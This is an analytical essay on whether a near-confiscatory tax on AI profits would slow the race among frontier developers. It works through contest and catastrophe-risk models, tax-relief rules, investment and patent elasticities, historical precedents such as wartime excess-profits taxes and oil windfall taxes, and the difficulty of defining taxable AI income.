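The algebra in the last row is right, though the result looks like a mistake. Each dollar of spending costs a company only ten cents, while the untaxed part of the prize is still worth 10 to it. Together, the companies therefore spend more than the whole prize is worth, and the government pays out 128.25 in relief while taking 81 from the winner. No legislature would tolerate that for long, but a milder version seems possible. At a rate of 80%, each company would spend 26.25, which is still 40% more than without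 a tax.

These figures are illustrative and rest on strong assumptions. The companies are identical, choose their spending at the same moment, have all the cash they need and don't mind risk. The prize is the same size however much they spend, and second place is worth nothing. Everyone expects the tax to last.

The value of N is invented too, and the results are sensitive to it. If the prize were half money and half everything else, a 90% tax with no relief would cut spending by only 45%, while one with full relief would multiply it by 5.5. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) recommends taxing AI partly because a tax would reduce what contestants stand to win. But it also describes a nearly religious belief in technology as humanity's saviour, a motive that no tax would affect.

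The results depend less on how strongly spending affects the odds. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes the general model, which raises each contestant's spending to a power before calculating the shares. For equal companies, the power affects how much they spend. With no relief or full relief, though, it doesn't affect the percentage by which the tax changes that spending, as long as the power isn't so high that this equilibrium breaks down.

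### How much relief is too much?

If companies get relief worth s on each dollar they spend, win or lose, a tax slows this contest only when s is less than the tax rate multiplied by the share of the prize that is money. In the example, that limit is 90% of 90%, or 81 cents. An American company in the excess-profits bracket got the same relief on a dollar of advertising in 1942. With relief of 50 cents, each company would spend about 7.1, and with 80 cents about 17.8, which is close to the untaxed amount. Moderate relief therefore weakens the tax's slowing effect fairly little, and most of the weakening comes as relief approaches 81 cents.

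If the whole prize were taxed, a tax with full relief would not change spending at any rate below 100%. The economist E. Cary Brown published the general form of this result in 1948. If a government lets a company deduct an investment in full at once, and pays the company the tax value of the deduction in cash when it has no profit to deduct from, the government becomes a silent partner. At a tax rate of 80%, the government puts up $800 million of a $1 billion project and the owners put in $200 million. If the project returns $1.5 billion, the government takes $1.2 billion and the owners get $300 million. The owners gain 50%, the same as without the tax, so any project that was worth doing before the tax still is.

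Economists call this a cash-flow tax and mostly regard its neutrality as a virtue. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain that full expensing, with no deduction for interest, would in theory confine the tax to rents, meaning returns above the minimum needed to attract investment. A company that deducted both its chips and the interest on the loan that bought them would get relief twice. But neutrality is a defect if the goal is to slow a race. The tax would slow it through features that a public finance textbook would list as faults, such as denying refunds and spreading deductions over many years.

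Korinek and Lockwood add that gains and losses are hard to treat alike in practice, and that high returns may be payment for risk instead of rent. The contest shows how such a return can be mistaken for rent. The winner spends 18.75 and collects 100, but each company expected to gain only 6.25 when it entered, and it entered because of the chance of the 100. So a race's winnings are not the kind of windfall Gordon and Patel have in mind, and taxing them reduces investment unless the government also shares the losers' costs.

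Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave made a related argument about risk in 1944. An investor might stake $10 million on a gamble that will either gain $15 million or lose $10 million. An 80% tax with a full loss offset turns this into a gain of $3 million or a loss of $2 million. If she stakes $50 million instead, she again stands to gain $15 million or lose $10 million after tax, and the government takes the other 80% of the gain or loss. A tax with a full loss offset can therefore increase the total risk people take. Without the offset, she would gain $3 million or lose $10 million on the original stake, and would probably decline the gamble.

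### Exempting a normal return on capital

An excess-profits tax can also distort investment if its exemption is set wrongly. In principle, exempting a normal return on capital has the same effect as expensing, but spreads the relief over time. The government doesn't tax the yearly return that owners need on the money they have tied up, so the tax doesn't change which data centres are worth building. This works only if the law sets the exempt return correctly, and at near-confiscatory rates a small error has a large effect.

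Suppose a company is considering a $1 billion data centre. Its owners need a return of 6% a year, and it already has other profit in an 80% tax bracket.

- If the law exempts 6%, the company builds the data centre if it will earn at least 6%.
- If the law exempts 8%, the company will build it even at a loss of 2% a year. The data centre loses $20 million and adds $80 million to the exemption, so taxable excess profit falls by $100 million and the tax bill by $80 million. The owners end up $60 million ahead, which is the 6% they wanted.
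- If the law exempts 4%, the data centre has to earn 14%.

Each percentage point of error moves the required return four points in the opposite direction. A legislature worried about discouraging investment will tend to be too generous, as Congress was in the 1940s when it counted new capital at 125% of its value. The exemption also favours companies that own their data centres over those that rent. A developer that rents compute can deduct the rent, but renting adds nothing to its capital. The data centre's owner gets the exemption, which gives it a reason to build more.

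### Developers that need investors, and companies that don't

A developer without profits is close to the case where only the winner gets relief. It can carry its losses forward, but they reduce its tax only if it later makes enough profit to use them, which may take years. By the arithmetic above, its spending falls by about two thirds.

Outside investors strengthen this effect because they get no share of N. A pension fund gains no prestige when a company it partly owns builds the most capable model. Suppose founders run each company, care about both parts of the prize, and will give investors as much of the after-tax money as it takes to raise funds. Investors will put in money only as long as they expect to get it back.

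Without a tax, a one-in-four chance of 90 is worth 22.5 to investors. That is more than the 18.75 the founders want to spend, so the investors' limit makes no difference. With a 90% tax and no relief, the same chance is worth only 2.25:

| Tax treatment | What owners who value the whole prize spend | What investors who value only money will fund |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 18.75 | 18.75 (limit of 22.5 not reached) |
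| 90% tax, no relief | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 90% tax, relief for the winner only | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 90% tax, relief for everyone | 35.6 | 22.5 |

The earlier arithmetic on OpenAI's valuation didn't show whether a tax would cut the company's spending or only make its owners poorer. In this model, the company would spend much less unless it got refunds. With full refunds it would spend more, but investors would limit the increase to a fifth because they won't pay for power and prestige. This limit applies only to money a company has yet to raise, not to Anthropic's existing cash.

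Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large taxable profits from other businesses, so they can use deductions at once. How much they save depends on the tax rate on the profit they deduct from. If the government taxed all of Alphabet's profit at 90%, each dollar the company spent on AI research would cut its tax by 90 cents. If the government taxed only AI income at 90% and let Alphabet deduct AI research from its search profit, which would still be taxed at the ordinary 21%, each dollar would cut its tax by 21 cents.

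Differences in relief between companies can decide whether the tax slows the race at all. Suppose two of the four companies are giants that get full relief at 90%, or 90 cents per dollar spent, and the other two are specialists that get none. Everyone values the prize as before. The specialists drop out, because each dollar they spend would buy a chance of winning worth only 20 cents to them. The giants spend 47.5 each, which brings total spending to 95, compared with 75 before the tax. If the giants' relief is only 21 cents per dollar, total spending falls to about 16 and all four companies stay in, though each giant is about twice as likely to win as each specialist.

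Taxing a large company's whole profit may be the worst choice, although it seems to reach the money behind AI research. The company deducts its research spending before the tax applies, so the money it spends on research is never taxed. A separate tax on AI income would work much better if companies couldn't deduct AI spending from their other profit at the high rate. It would need a workable definition of AI income and a rule to stop profitable companies from buying loss-making developers for their deductions.

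The increase to 95 depends on the giants valuing something besides money. If N were zero, they would spend 45 in total, less than the 67.5 that the four companies would spend without a tax. So a shareholder-controlled company with no interest in power or prestige would be less of a problem than one whose founder controls the votes and wants to be first.

### Taxing every rival at once

Much of the spending in a contest cancels out. If four companies spend 18.75 each, every one of them has a one-in-four chance of winning, the same as if they had spent 3.6 each. A tax on all of them could therefore greatly reduce spending without changing who is likely to win.

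The companies would still dislike the tax. With no relief, each one's expected gain falls from 6.25 to 1.19. But the government collects 81, and if it returned a quarter of this in equal payments that did not depend on spending, the companies would be as well off as before and the tax would still slow the race. The public may object to paying AI developers, however.

Taxing only one company would reduce spending much less. If the government taxed one of the four at 90%, with no relief, that company would drop out. The other three would raise their spending from 18.75 to 22.2 each, and total spending would fall by 11% instead of 81%. An untaxed foreign rival would weaken a domestic tax in a similar way.

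The debate over the Windfall Clause raises many of the same questions. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could earn only through a transformative breakthrough. Companies would make the promise before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The main purpose was to share the benefits of AI rather than to slow the race.

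Critics objected that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, so the more public-spirited developers would find it harder to raise money and be less likely to win. Supporters suggested that companies could pay in shares instead of cash. That doesn't help much, because an investor's stake is worth the future profit it entitles them to, and a fixed donation reduces that profit whatever form it takes. A tax avoids the problem among domestic companies, since none of them can opt out.

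In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked whether the clause would also make a race safer. They added it to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each company has a given capability and chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a company down, and the fastest company wins. Enmity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how bad a company thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to 100%.

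With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20%. If every company has promised to donate 80% of the prize, and each regards the donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster, the chance rises to 84%, according to the formula in Bova and colleagues. Companies have less reason to cut corners when most of the prize goes to the same good causes whoever wins. Bova and colleagues find that in a typical race between two companies, both would gain from promising the entire prize, as long as both consider the donations no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed.

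This is encouraging for a tax, but the improvement depends on companies valuing the causes that receive the money. If they regard the donations as worthless, the chance of avoiding disaster in the example stays at 20% however much they give away, because the clause then shrinks the payoffs of the winner and the losers in the same proportion. Likewise, companies that consider tax revenue wasted would behave no more safely under an 80% tax. Spending the revenue on something developers care about, such as safety research, might therefore slow them more than paying it into the general budget.

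### Races in which the main cost is danger

In the Tullock contest, a company holds back because spending costs money. A profits tax works differently in several recent models, where a company holds back because going faster might cause a catastrophe that destroys every company, including itself.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop. A company with better technology earns more, but each advance at the frontier risks a catastrophe that ends all profits for good. Each company compares the percentage by which another step would raise its profit with the chance that the step causes a catastrophe. A flat tax changes neither number. If a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar, its gain from racing and its loss in a catastrophe both shrink by 80%.

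A tax with an exemption does make companies race less. Suppose a company makes $10 billion, and another step would raise this to $11 billion. Under a flat 80% tax, its after-tax profit would rise from $2 billion to $2.2 billion, the same 10% increase as before tax. If the first $8 billion were exempt, it would rise from $8.4 billion to $8.6 billion, an increase of only 2.4%. Because the company would have little to gain compared with what it could lose, in this model it would stop much sooner. So a high marginal rate with a low average rate slows a dangerous race better than a high rate on everything. The exemption should be a fixed sum, because one that grows with capital would reward companies for building more.

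Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a similar race among three developers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between research and customers. One wins a commercial prize, and all keep an ordinary business if no catastrophe happens.

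Gan does not model a tax, and a flat tax would again change nothing, because it would shrink the prize and the ordinary business alike. But one of Gan's variations resembles a tax on the prize alone. When Gan cuts the prize to a third and leaves the ordinary business as it was, the developers reduce research from 50% to 8.4% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. By Gan's formulas, an 80% tax on the prize alone would cut research further, to between 3% and 8% of compute.

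The tax slows development less than it cuts research. With research at about 8% of compute, the takeoff period lasts 29 months instead of 18. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Gan also assumes that the total supply of compute doubles every six months, so a developer that slows down has more compute at each later stage. If these assumptions are roughly right, a tax could remove most of the compute from research and lengthen the takeoff period by less than a year.

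Gan's numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that untaxed developers would put half their compute into research. The direction of the result is more believable than its size.

In Gan's model, as in the Tullock contest, a rule that binds every developer works better than restraint by one. If one developer slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of compute. The drop in risk is 27% of what it would be if the same rule bound all three.

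Slowing the race does not always make it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company less always delays general AI. This also lowers the risk when there are many companies, but when there are few, they may cut safety and raise the risk. "The answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager reach a comparable result for the price of compute in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). Among similar developers, more expensive compute promotes safety only if performance improves faster than safety as developers use more compute.

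Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are enough companies, they race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A tax on profit could do little to weaken this motive unless it drove some of the companies out.

Supporters of the tax hope that once the money is gone, the people who remain will find it easier to agree on a pace. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is large compared with the gain from another step, each company wants to stop if its rival does too. A tax with a fixed exemption would make companies reach that point sooner. But they also have to see each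 other stop and trust each other to behave sensibly. If either company takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, both may race on until disaster, even though each would rather stop.

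## How strongly do investment and research respond to tax rates?

Economists measure the response to a tax with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in investment, for example, when the share of income kept after tax changes by 1%. They use the share kept because it determines how much an owner gains by earning more. At a tax rate of 21%, a company keeps 79 cents of each extra dollar of profit. If the rate rises by one point, the company keeps 78 cents, or 1.3% less, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies that investment falls by about 0.6%. A one-point rise from 89% to 90% cuts the amount kept from 11 cents to 10, or by 9%, so the same elasticity implies that investment falls by nearly 5%.

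A move from 21% to 90% takes the share kept from 79 cents to 10, which is almost the same as halving it three times. If the elasticity, e, stays constant all the way, the taxed quantity ends at (10/79)^e of its starting level. The table shows how much would remain at three tax rates, compared with a rate of 21%:

| Elasticity | 35% rate | 80% rate | 90% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 76% | 66% |
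| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 36% |
| 1 | 82% | 25% | 13% |

At ordinary tax rates, it doesn't matter very much which elasticity is right. At a 90% rate, two thirds of the activity would survive if the elasticity is 0.2, but only an eighth would if it is 1.

This extrapolation is unsafe, mainly because it goes far beyond the evidence. The 2017 US tax law cut the federal rate on company profits from 35% to 21%, a very large change by peacetime standards. After the cut, companies kept 79 cents of each dollar of profit, up from 65. Getting from 79 cents down to 10 would take more than ten successive changes of that proportional size.

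The elasticity probably wouldn't stay constant over such a large change in tax rates either, because it depends partly on how easily companies can avoid the tax. A scheme that costs 30 cents for each dollar of profit it hides loses money when the tax rate is 21%, but saves 60 cents per dollar at 90%. Real investment can also fall suddenly. A project may go ahead in full at 60% and 70%, then stop when a slightly higher rate pushes its return below the minimum its owners will accept. The elasticity also leaves out tax relief for spending, which determined whether a 90% tax reduced or increased spending in the contest model.

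### Reported profit and real activity

A developer can report less profit without slowing its AI work, either by buying more compute and deducting the cost or by booking its profit in another country. A large elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported profit responds to tax rates, therefore means that a higher tax would raise less revenue, but it is little evidence that the tax would slow the race.

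Estimates for companies vary widely. Michael Devereux, Li Liu and Simon Loretz (2014) used British tax returns to measure how many companies bunched just below the profit levels at which their marginal tax rate rose. They estimated an elasticity of 0.13 to 0.17 for companies with profits around £300,000, and more than 0.5 for those with profits around £10,000. Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.9 for the United States in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2021).

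If the elasticity were 0.9 at every tax rate, replacing the 21% tax with a 90% tax would shrink reported profit to 16% of its starting level and raise a third less revenue. If it were 0.15, the 90% tax would raise about three times as much as the old one. Neither elasticity comes from companies facing a rate near 90%, so a government could not know before introducing one whether its revenue would rise or fall.

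### Investment, write-offs and the 2017 tax cut

Studies of investment are more useful here because they count buildings and equipment. *The Effects of Tax Rules on Nonresidential Fixed Investment* (Feldstein and Jun, 1986) compared US business investment over about three decades with the return that investors kept after all taxes. It estimated that cutting the overall effective tax rate by ten percentage points raised net investment by about 13%. In the late 1970s, taxes on companies and their investors together took 67% of the return. A ten-point cut would have raised the share investors kept from 33% to 43%, an increase of 30%, so the elasticity of investment with respect to that share is just under 0.5.

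That figure covers net investment, which leaves out the replacement of old equipment. In the late 1970s, total investment was nearly four times net investment, so the same dollar change gives an elasticity of only about 0.14. AI chips go out of date quickly, so replacement makes up much of a developer's spending. The lower figure may therefore be the better guide to its total spending, at least at first.

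Feldstein and Jun called their results preliminary because recessions, high interest rates and a soaring dollar had all affected investment at the same time as the tax changes. The economist Barry Bosworth had pointed out that purchases of computers and leased cars accounted for the whole rise in total investment as a share of national output in the early 1980s. Feldstein and Jun replied that other industries had special reasons to invest unusually little. It would be just as difficult to isolate the effect of an AI tax, since fast technical progress makes companies buy computers whatever the tax rules are.

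Later studies compared companies that the same law affected differently. Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied "bonus depreciation", which let American companies deduct more of the cost of new equipment immediately. It most helped industries that buy long-lived equipment, which would otherwise have waited longest for their deductions. They reported in 2017 that it had raised eligible investment by about 10% in 2001–2004 and 17% in 2008–2010. Companies responded strongly when the deduction reduced their current tax bill, but hardly at all when it would only reduce later ones. A profitable developer such as Alphabet would therefore probably respond more to write-off rules than one with losses.

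Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Zwick used a similar comparison to study the 2017 tax law. Companies with an average-sized tax cut increased their US investment by about 20% relative to companies whose taxes did not change. If the cut in the headline rate had caused the whole difference, the elasticity would be about 0.9. But the law also let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, so the lower rate caused only part of it.

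### Research spending and patents

Most studies of tax and R&D concern credits that make research cheaper. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen examined nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997. They found that a 10% fall in the after-tax cost of R&D raised spending on it by about 1% in the short run and almost 10% in the long run. Some of the increase may be ordinary spending that companies relabelled as research.

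These results apply more directly to withdrawing tax relief for research than to raising the tax rate. If a profitable developer can deduct its research at 21%, a dollar of research costs it 79 cents after tax. If the government ended the deduction but left the rate unchanged, the same research would cost a dollar, or 27% more, and the long-run estimate implies that the developer would do about a fifth less.

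Spending on research can also fall by more than the research itself. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US government funding for R&D had raised the pay of scientists and engineers, and that studies that ignored this could overstate the funding's effect on research by 30% to 50%. A tax might do the reverse, with part of the fall in spending coming from lower pay. Leading AI researchers earn far more than they could in most other jobs, so developers could cut their pay considerably before many of them left the field.

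Akcigit and colleagues followed American inventors through patent records from 1920 onwards and compiled a history of state corporate taxes from old handbooks. A state with a growing economy may change its taxes and also produce more patents for reasons unrelated to the tax change, so some of their tests used changes in federal tax rates, which no single state controls.

Responses at the state level were very large. When companies in a state kept 1% more of their profit, the number of patents rose by 1.3% to 2.8%. Most of this came from inventors moving between states, which a national tax would not cause. The elasticity for an individual inventor working at a company was 0.49, while inventors who worked for themselves did not respond to corporate tax. Citations fell roughly in line with patents, so higher taxes seem to have reduced important inventions about as much as trivial ones.

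With an elasticity of 0.49, a 90% tax would cut company patents to 36% of their current level. The highest state-level elasticity estimate would cut them to 0.3%. That result isn't credible, and it shows that estimates based on modest tax differences can be unreliable when applied to a 90% tax. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI research because developers keep much of their work secret.

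Akcigit and colleagues note that a corporate tax might reduce research even at companies that can deduct every cost, because some can't easily borrow and have to pay for research out of past profits.

### Taxes with very high rates or sudden changes

Four episodes come closer to a near-confiscatory tax, although they differ in what the government taxed:

| Tax | What it fell on | Rates |
|---|---|---|
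| US personal income tax, 1919–1941 | Individuals' income | Top rate between 24% and 87% |
| US undistributed profits tax, 1936–1937 | Profit that companies kept | 7% to 27%, on top of the ordinary tax |
| US oil windfall tax, 1980–1988 | Output, by taxing part of the price of each barrel | 22.5% to 70% |
| UK Energy Profits Levy, since 2022 | Profit from producing oil and gas | 25% at first, now 38%, or 78% with other taxes |

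The top US income tax rate was 77% at the end of the First World War, 24% in 1929 and 79% in 1936. Romer and Romer (2011), in *The Effects of Marginal Tax Rates*, used these swings to study the richest 0.05% of American households, or about 25,000 tax returns a year. They divided the returns into ten income groups. Because each new law changed rates more for some groups than for others, they could compare the groups within the same year, which removed the effect of booms and slumps that affected every group.

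Romer and Romer found an elasticity of taxable income of only 0.19, and between 0.12 and 0.38 when they varied the method. On the main estimate, a tax rate of 84% would raise the most revenue. They suggest that a simple tax system with few deductions helped keep the response small.

They also found no sign that higher tax rates reduced the production of machinery or the construction of factories and offices. Construction more than quadrupled after the tax increase of 1919. But a 1% rise in the share of income kept after tax did lead to nearly 1% more new incorporations after about a year, though some of these were existing businesses that had only changed their legal form. The evidence on investment and incorporations is weaker because it compares the whole economy in different years, including the Depression.

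The interwar experience weakens the claim that investors flee as soon as rates pass 70%. But those high rates applied to individuals, while the ordinary corporate rate stayed between 11% and 13.75% from 1922 to 1933. Rich families could leave profits inside companies and pay the lower rate, an option that an 80% tax on AI companies would remove.

Reynolds (2021), of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes the use of the interwar estimates to support very high rates. He argues that the rate that raises the most revenue may greatly harm long-term growth, and quotes Goolsbee's point that the economic cost of a tax rises with the square of its rate. This is a serious argument against a general income tax of 84%. It is weaker against a tax meant to hold back one industry, although supporters of such a tax would still have to accept losing useful AI products.

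President Roosevelt proposed the undistributed profits tax without warning in March 1936. Under it, companies paid nothing on profit they distributed as dividends and a rising rate on profit they kept. A company that had $1 million of profit left after ordinary tax and kept half of it owed $75,000.

Large companies, those with more than $50 million of assets, cut the share of profit they kept from 19.8% in 1935 to 4.9% in 1936, according to *Internal Finance and Investment* (Calomiris and Hubbard, 1993). Small companies kept much more and paid the tax. Raising money from outsiders was expensive for them. In one sample of companies with less than $5 million of assets, selling shares cost 20% to 27% of the money raised.

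Calomiris and Hubbard examined 273 listed manufacturers. Almost a quarter kept more than 40% of their profit and so paid the top rates, and many of these were in the growth industries of the day. Investment by the top-rate companies rose and fell with their cash flow, even after allowing for how investors rated their prospects. The other companies showed no such pattern.

In the study, companies that depended on their own cash and had no cheap way to replace it invested less when they had less cash, so a tax on profit is likely to hurt companies like these. The study doesn't estimate how much investment the tax prevented, and a top rate of 27% is far from confiscatory.

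The 1980 windfall profit tax on oil took a percentage of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price. Producers could not subtract the cost of drilling or pumping, so despite its name, the tax did not fall on profit. If oil from an older well sold for $35 and the base price was $15, the 70% rate took $14. A well that cost $22 a barrel to run would have made $13 a barrel before the tax and lost $1 after it, whereas a tax on profit would have left it worth running.

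The marginal rate was close to confiscatory. Producers paid ordinary corporate tax, which was 46% at the time, on what remained after this tax, so the owner of an older well kept about 16 cents of each extra dollar in the price.

In *Taxes and U.S. Oil Production*, Rao followed 140,672 California wells month by month. Some kinds of oil faced much higher tax rates than others, which let her separate the tax's effect from that of changes in the oil market. She found that oil production had an elasticity of about 0.3 with respect to the after-tax price. In the example above, the tax cut that price by 40%, which would mean about 14% less oil. Most of the drop came from wells pumping more slowly, and few shut down. Producers knew the tax was temporary and had reason to leave oil in the ground until it ended, so Rao thinks a permanent tax would have had a smaller effect.

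The tax raised $80 billion before deductions, compared with the $393 billion officials had projected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. Revenue fell short in large part because world oil prices fell.

Rao studied existing wells, but the decision to look for new oil is more like the decision to train a new model. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 changes in taxes on oil output worldwide between 2000 and 2019, comparing what the same company did in countries that changed their taxes with what it did in countries that did not. A one-percentage-point increase in the tax reduced spending on exploration by 2.6% on average, and by 4.1% after the first five years. The elasticity of exploration spending with respect to the after-tax price was 1.96. Production from existing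 conventional fields did not change.

An AI tax could follow the same course. Developers would keep selling access to models they had already trained, as oil companies kept pumping from wells they had already drilled, but would spend less on the next generation. But a tax that takes more than five years to reach its full effect may be too late to slow this race.

Applying the figure of 1.96 to a tax on profit would also be a mistake. Ahlvik and colleagues studied taxes that gave no relief for exploration, and they left profit taxes out of their estimates because the effect of those taxes depends so much on deduction rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes* (2022) says that companies might respond to a temporary profits tax by investing more, to reduce the profit they have to report.

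Britain's Energy Profits Levy, which applies to oil and gas companies, is the nearest modern example of a near-confiscatory tax on one industry's profit. The government introduced it in May 2022 at 25%, on top of existing taxes of 40%, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. The levy rose to 35% in 2023 and 38% in November 2024, bringing the total tax rate to 78%. *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget forecaster, records that successive governments have moved the levy's end date from December 2025 to March 2030.

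But the levy began with very generous relief. Companies could save about 91 pence of tax on each pound they invested, although the total tax rate was only 65%. The relief therefore subsidised drilling by producers with enough profit to deduct from. The government reduced it in 2024.

Producers say that the levy has driven investment away. OEUK, the industry's trade association, predicts in *Chancellor faces key decision on North Sea tax* that production will fall by about 40% within five years unless the tax rules change. It also points out that the official forecast of the levy's revenue for 2023 to 2028 has dropped from £65.7 billion to £21.1 billion. But energy prices fell after 2022, which would have cut revenue even if companies had invested as planned, and OEUK's members would benefit from a lower tax.

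Other policies make it even harder to isolate the levy's effect. The government banned new drilling licences, and court cases delayed two major fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank, for several years. Ministers approved Jackdaw only in October 2026 (Lyon, 2026, *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling*). Healey's Budget assumed that companies would also develop other new discoveries while the levy was still in force. Investment has evidently continued under the levy, though the levy may well have reduced it.

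The total rate of 78% is also higher than what some companies pay and lower than what others pay. *Can the Chancellor stimulate investment in UK energy exploration and production*, by the accountancy firm RSM UK, explains that each of the three taxes has its own rules and that companies can't use losses from before the levy to reduce their levy payments. They can still use those losses against the other two taxes, and the OBR reports that some profitable producers have merged with companies that had large unused losses.

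The law firm Slaughter and May describes a permanent replacement that will tax revenue instead of profit, taking 35% of the amount above set prices for oil and gas. As with the American oil tax, this could discourage production more than a profits tax that raised the same amount, because companies would get no relief for their costs.

### Is frontier AI more or less responsive than the average firm?

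An elasticity of around 0.5 is a reasonable starting point for a lasting national tax with limited relief. Feldstein and Jun's estimate for net investment and Akcigit and colleagues' estimate for company inventors are both close to this, though the agreement may be partly luck, since the estimates are for different things and come from much lower tax rates. With an elasticity of 0.5, about half of the activity would remain at a tax rate of 80% and about a third at 90%. Several features of frontier AI could make the true elasticity higher or lower.

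A shortage of chips would weaken the response to a tax at first. Suppose chipmakers can produce a fixed number of advanced chips this year and developers want more. If a tax makes every developer willing to pay 30% less, the price falls until all the chips sell, and developers get as much compute as before for less money. Chipmakers would earn less profit, so over several years they would build fewer factories, and the tax would begin to limit the amount of compute too.

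Long contracts such as Anthropic's delay the response in a similar way. They could even make a developer more desperate for revenue in the short run.

Some AI developers should respond more strongly to tax rates than the average firm because they depend on outside capital. OpenAI, like the growing manufacturers of 1936, has no profitable older business to fund its investment. Unlike them, it can raise enormous sums cheaply while investors are enthusiastic, so the tax's effect on it would depend on whether they stayed enthusiastic.

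The size of the expected reward may matter most, and it probably makes developers less responsive to tax rates. Under a tax with no relief for spending, a project that investors expect to return $1.50 per dollar invested at a 21% rate would return only 19 cents at 90%, and no one would fund it. A project expected to return $10 at 21% would still return $1.27 at 90%. Ordinary industries have many projects of the first kind, which is why their investment responds fairly smoothly to tax. If investors see frontier AI as the second kind, even a 90% tax might not stop them, but a small further increase or a modest loss of confidence in AI could then reduce funding very quickly.

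## Can "AI-powered" be defined well enough to tax?

Investors can react to a 90% tax on AI income only if they know which income counts. The law has to define what counts as AI, specify a quantity that officials can measure from records, and set a rule for dividing income that comes partly from AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that a narrow tax base, such as electricity at AI data centres, needs clear boundaries, while a broad one, such as all cloud computing, is easier to administer but also taxes unrelated activity.

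### Why small errors matter at 90%

Suppose a software company makes $1 billion of profit. The company thinks 40% of it comes from AI, and the tax office thinks 60% does. If AI profit carries a 2% surcharge, they are arguing over $4 million. If AI profit is taxed at 90% and the rest at 21%, they are arguing over $138 million, enough to pay for years of litigation.

Mistakes about the boundary do more damage when the tax rate is high. Suppose two rival makers of accounting software each earn $100 million. If the law counts one program as AI and the other as ordinary software, the first company keeps $10 million and the second keeps $79 million, even though customers may hardly notice a difference between the programs. Under a 2% surcharge, the gap would be $2 million instead of $69 million. Shoup had the same worry about wartime rates.

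The effect of a tax rate also depends on what is taxed. A tax on revenue takes a share of profit equal to its rate divided by the profit margin. Michel's *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Cato Institute, 2026) applies a 3% revenue tax to a hypothetical data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15% margin. The tax comes to $6.6 million, or a fifth of the profit. A revenue tax would need a rate of 13.5% to take 90% of that profit. But the same rate would take 45% of the profit of a rival with a 30% margin, and 135% of the profit of one with a 10% margin.

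A near-confiscatory rate therefore makes sense only on profit. The government can use tokens, chips or revenue to help decide whose profit to tax, or it can tax them directly at a much lower rate.

### Five bases and five awkward cases

Lawmakers could tax a list of named AI companies, products their makers describe as AI-powered, tokens, computing power or chips, or developers above a certain size. The table shows how each option would apply to five awkward cases. In the last case, a firm downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and runs it on its own machines.

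| Case | Named companies | "AI-powered" products | Tokens | Computing power or chips | Developers above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search adverts ranked by a model | Covered only if the search company is on the list | Covered only if the company uses the label | Mostly missed, since ranking produces scores and not text | Covered, along with email and video | Covered if the company also trains very large models |
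| Trading firm's private model | Missed | Missed, because the firm sells no product | No sale, so no price to tax | Covered if the firm has enough chips | Missed unless the model is very large |
| Software with one AI feature | Missed | Covered, perhaps at its full price | Covered through the model's supplier | Covered through the data centre | Missed, but the supplier may be covered |
| Cloud company renting out chips | Missed unless listed | Unclear | Missed, because its customers produce the tokens | Covered | Missed unless it also trains models |
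| Open-weight model on a firm's own machines | Missed | Missed | No seller to report them | Missed if the firm has few machines | The firm is missed, but the developer may be covered |

A list of named companies gives the clearest boundary, but it would soon be out of date. Corporate groups also complicate it. If a law named xAI, legislators would have to decide whether it also taxed the rocket business of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Osmonbekov described Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The bill mentions OpenAI and Anthropic in its opening findings, but the part that imposes the tax covers categories of business and names no companies. These categories are wide enough to include chipmakers, cloud companies and makers of industrial robots.

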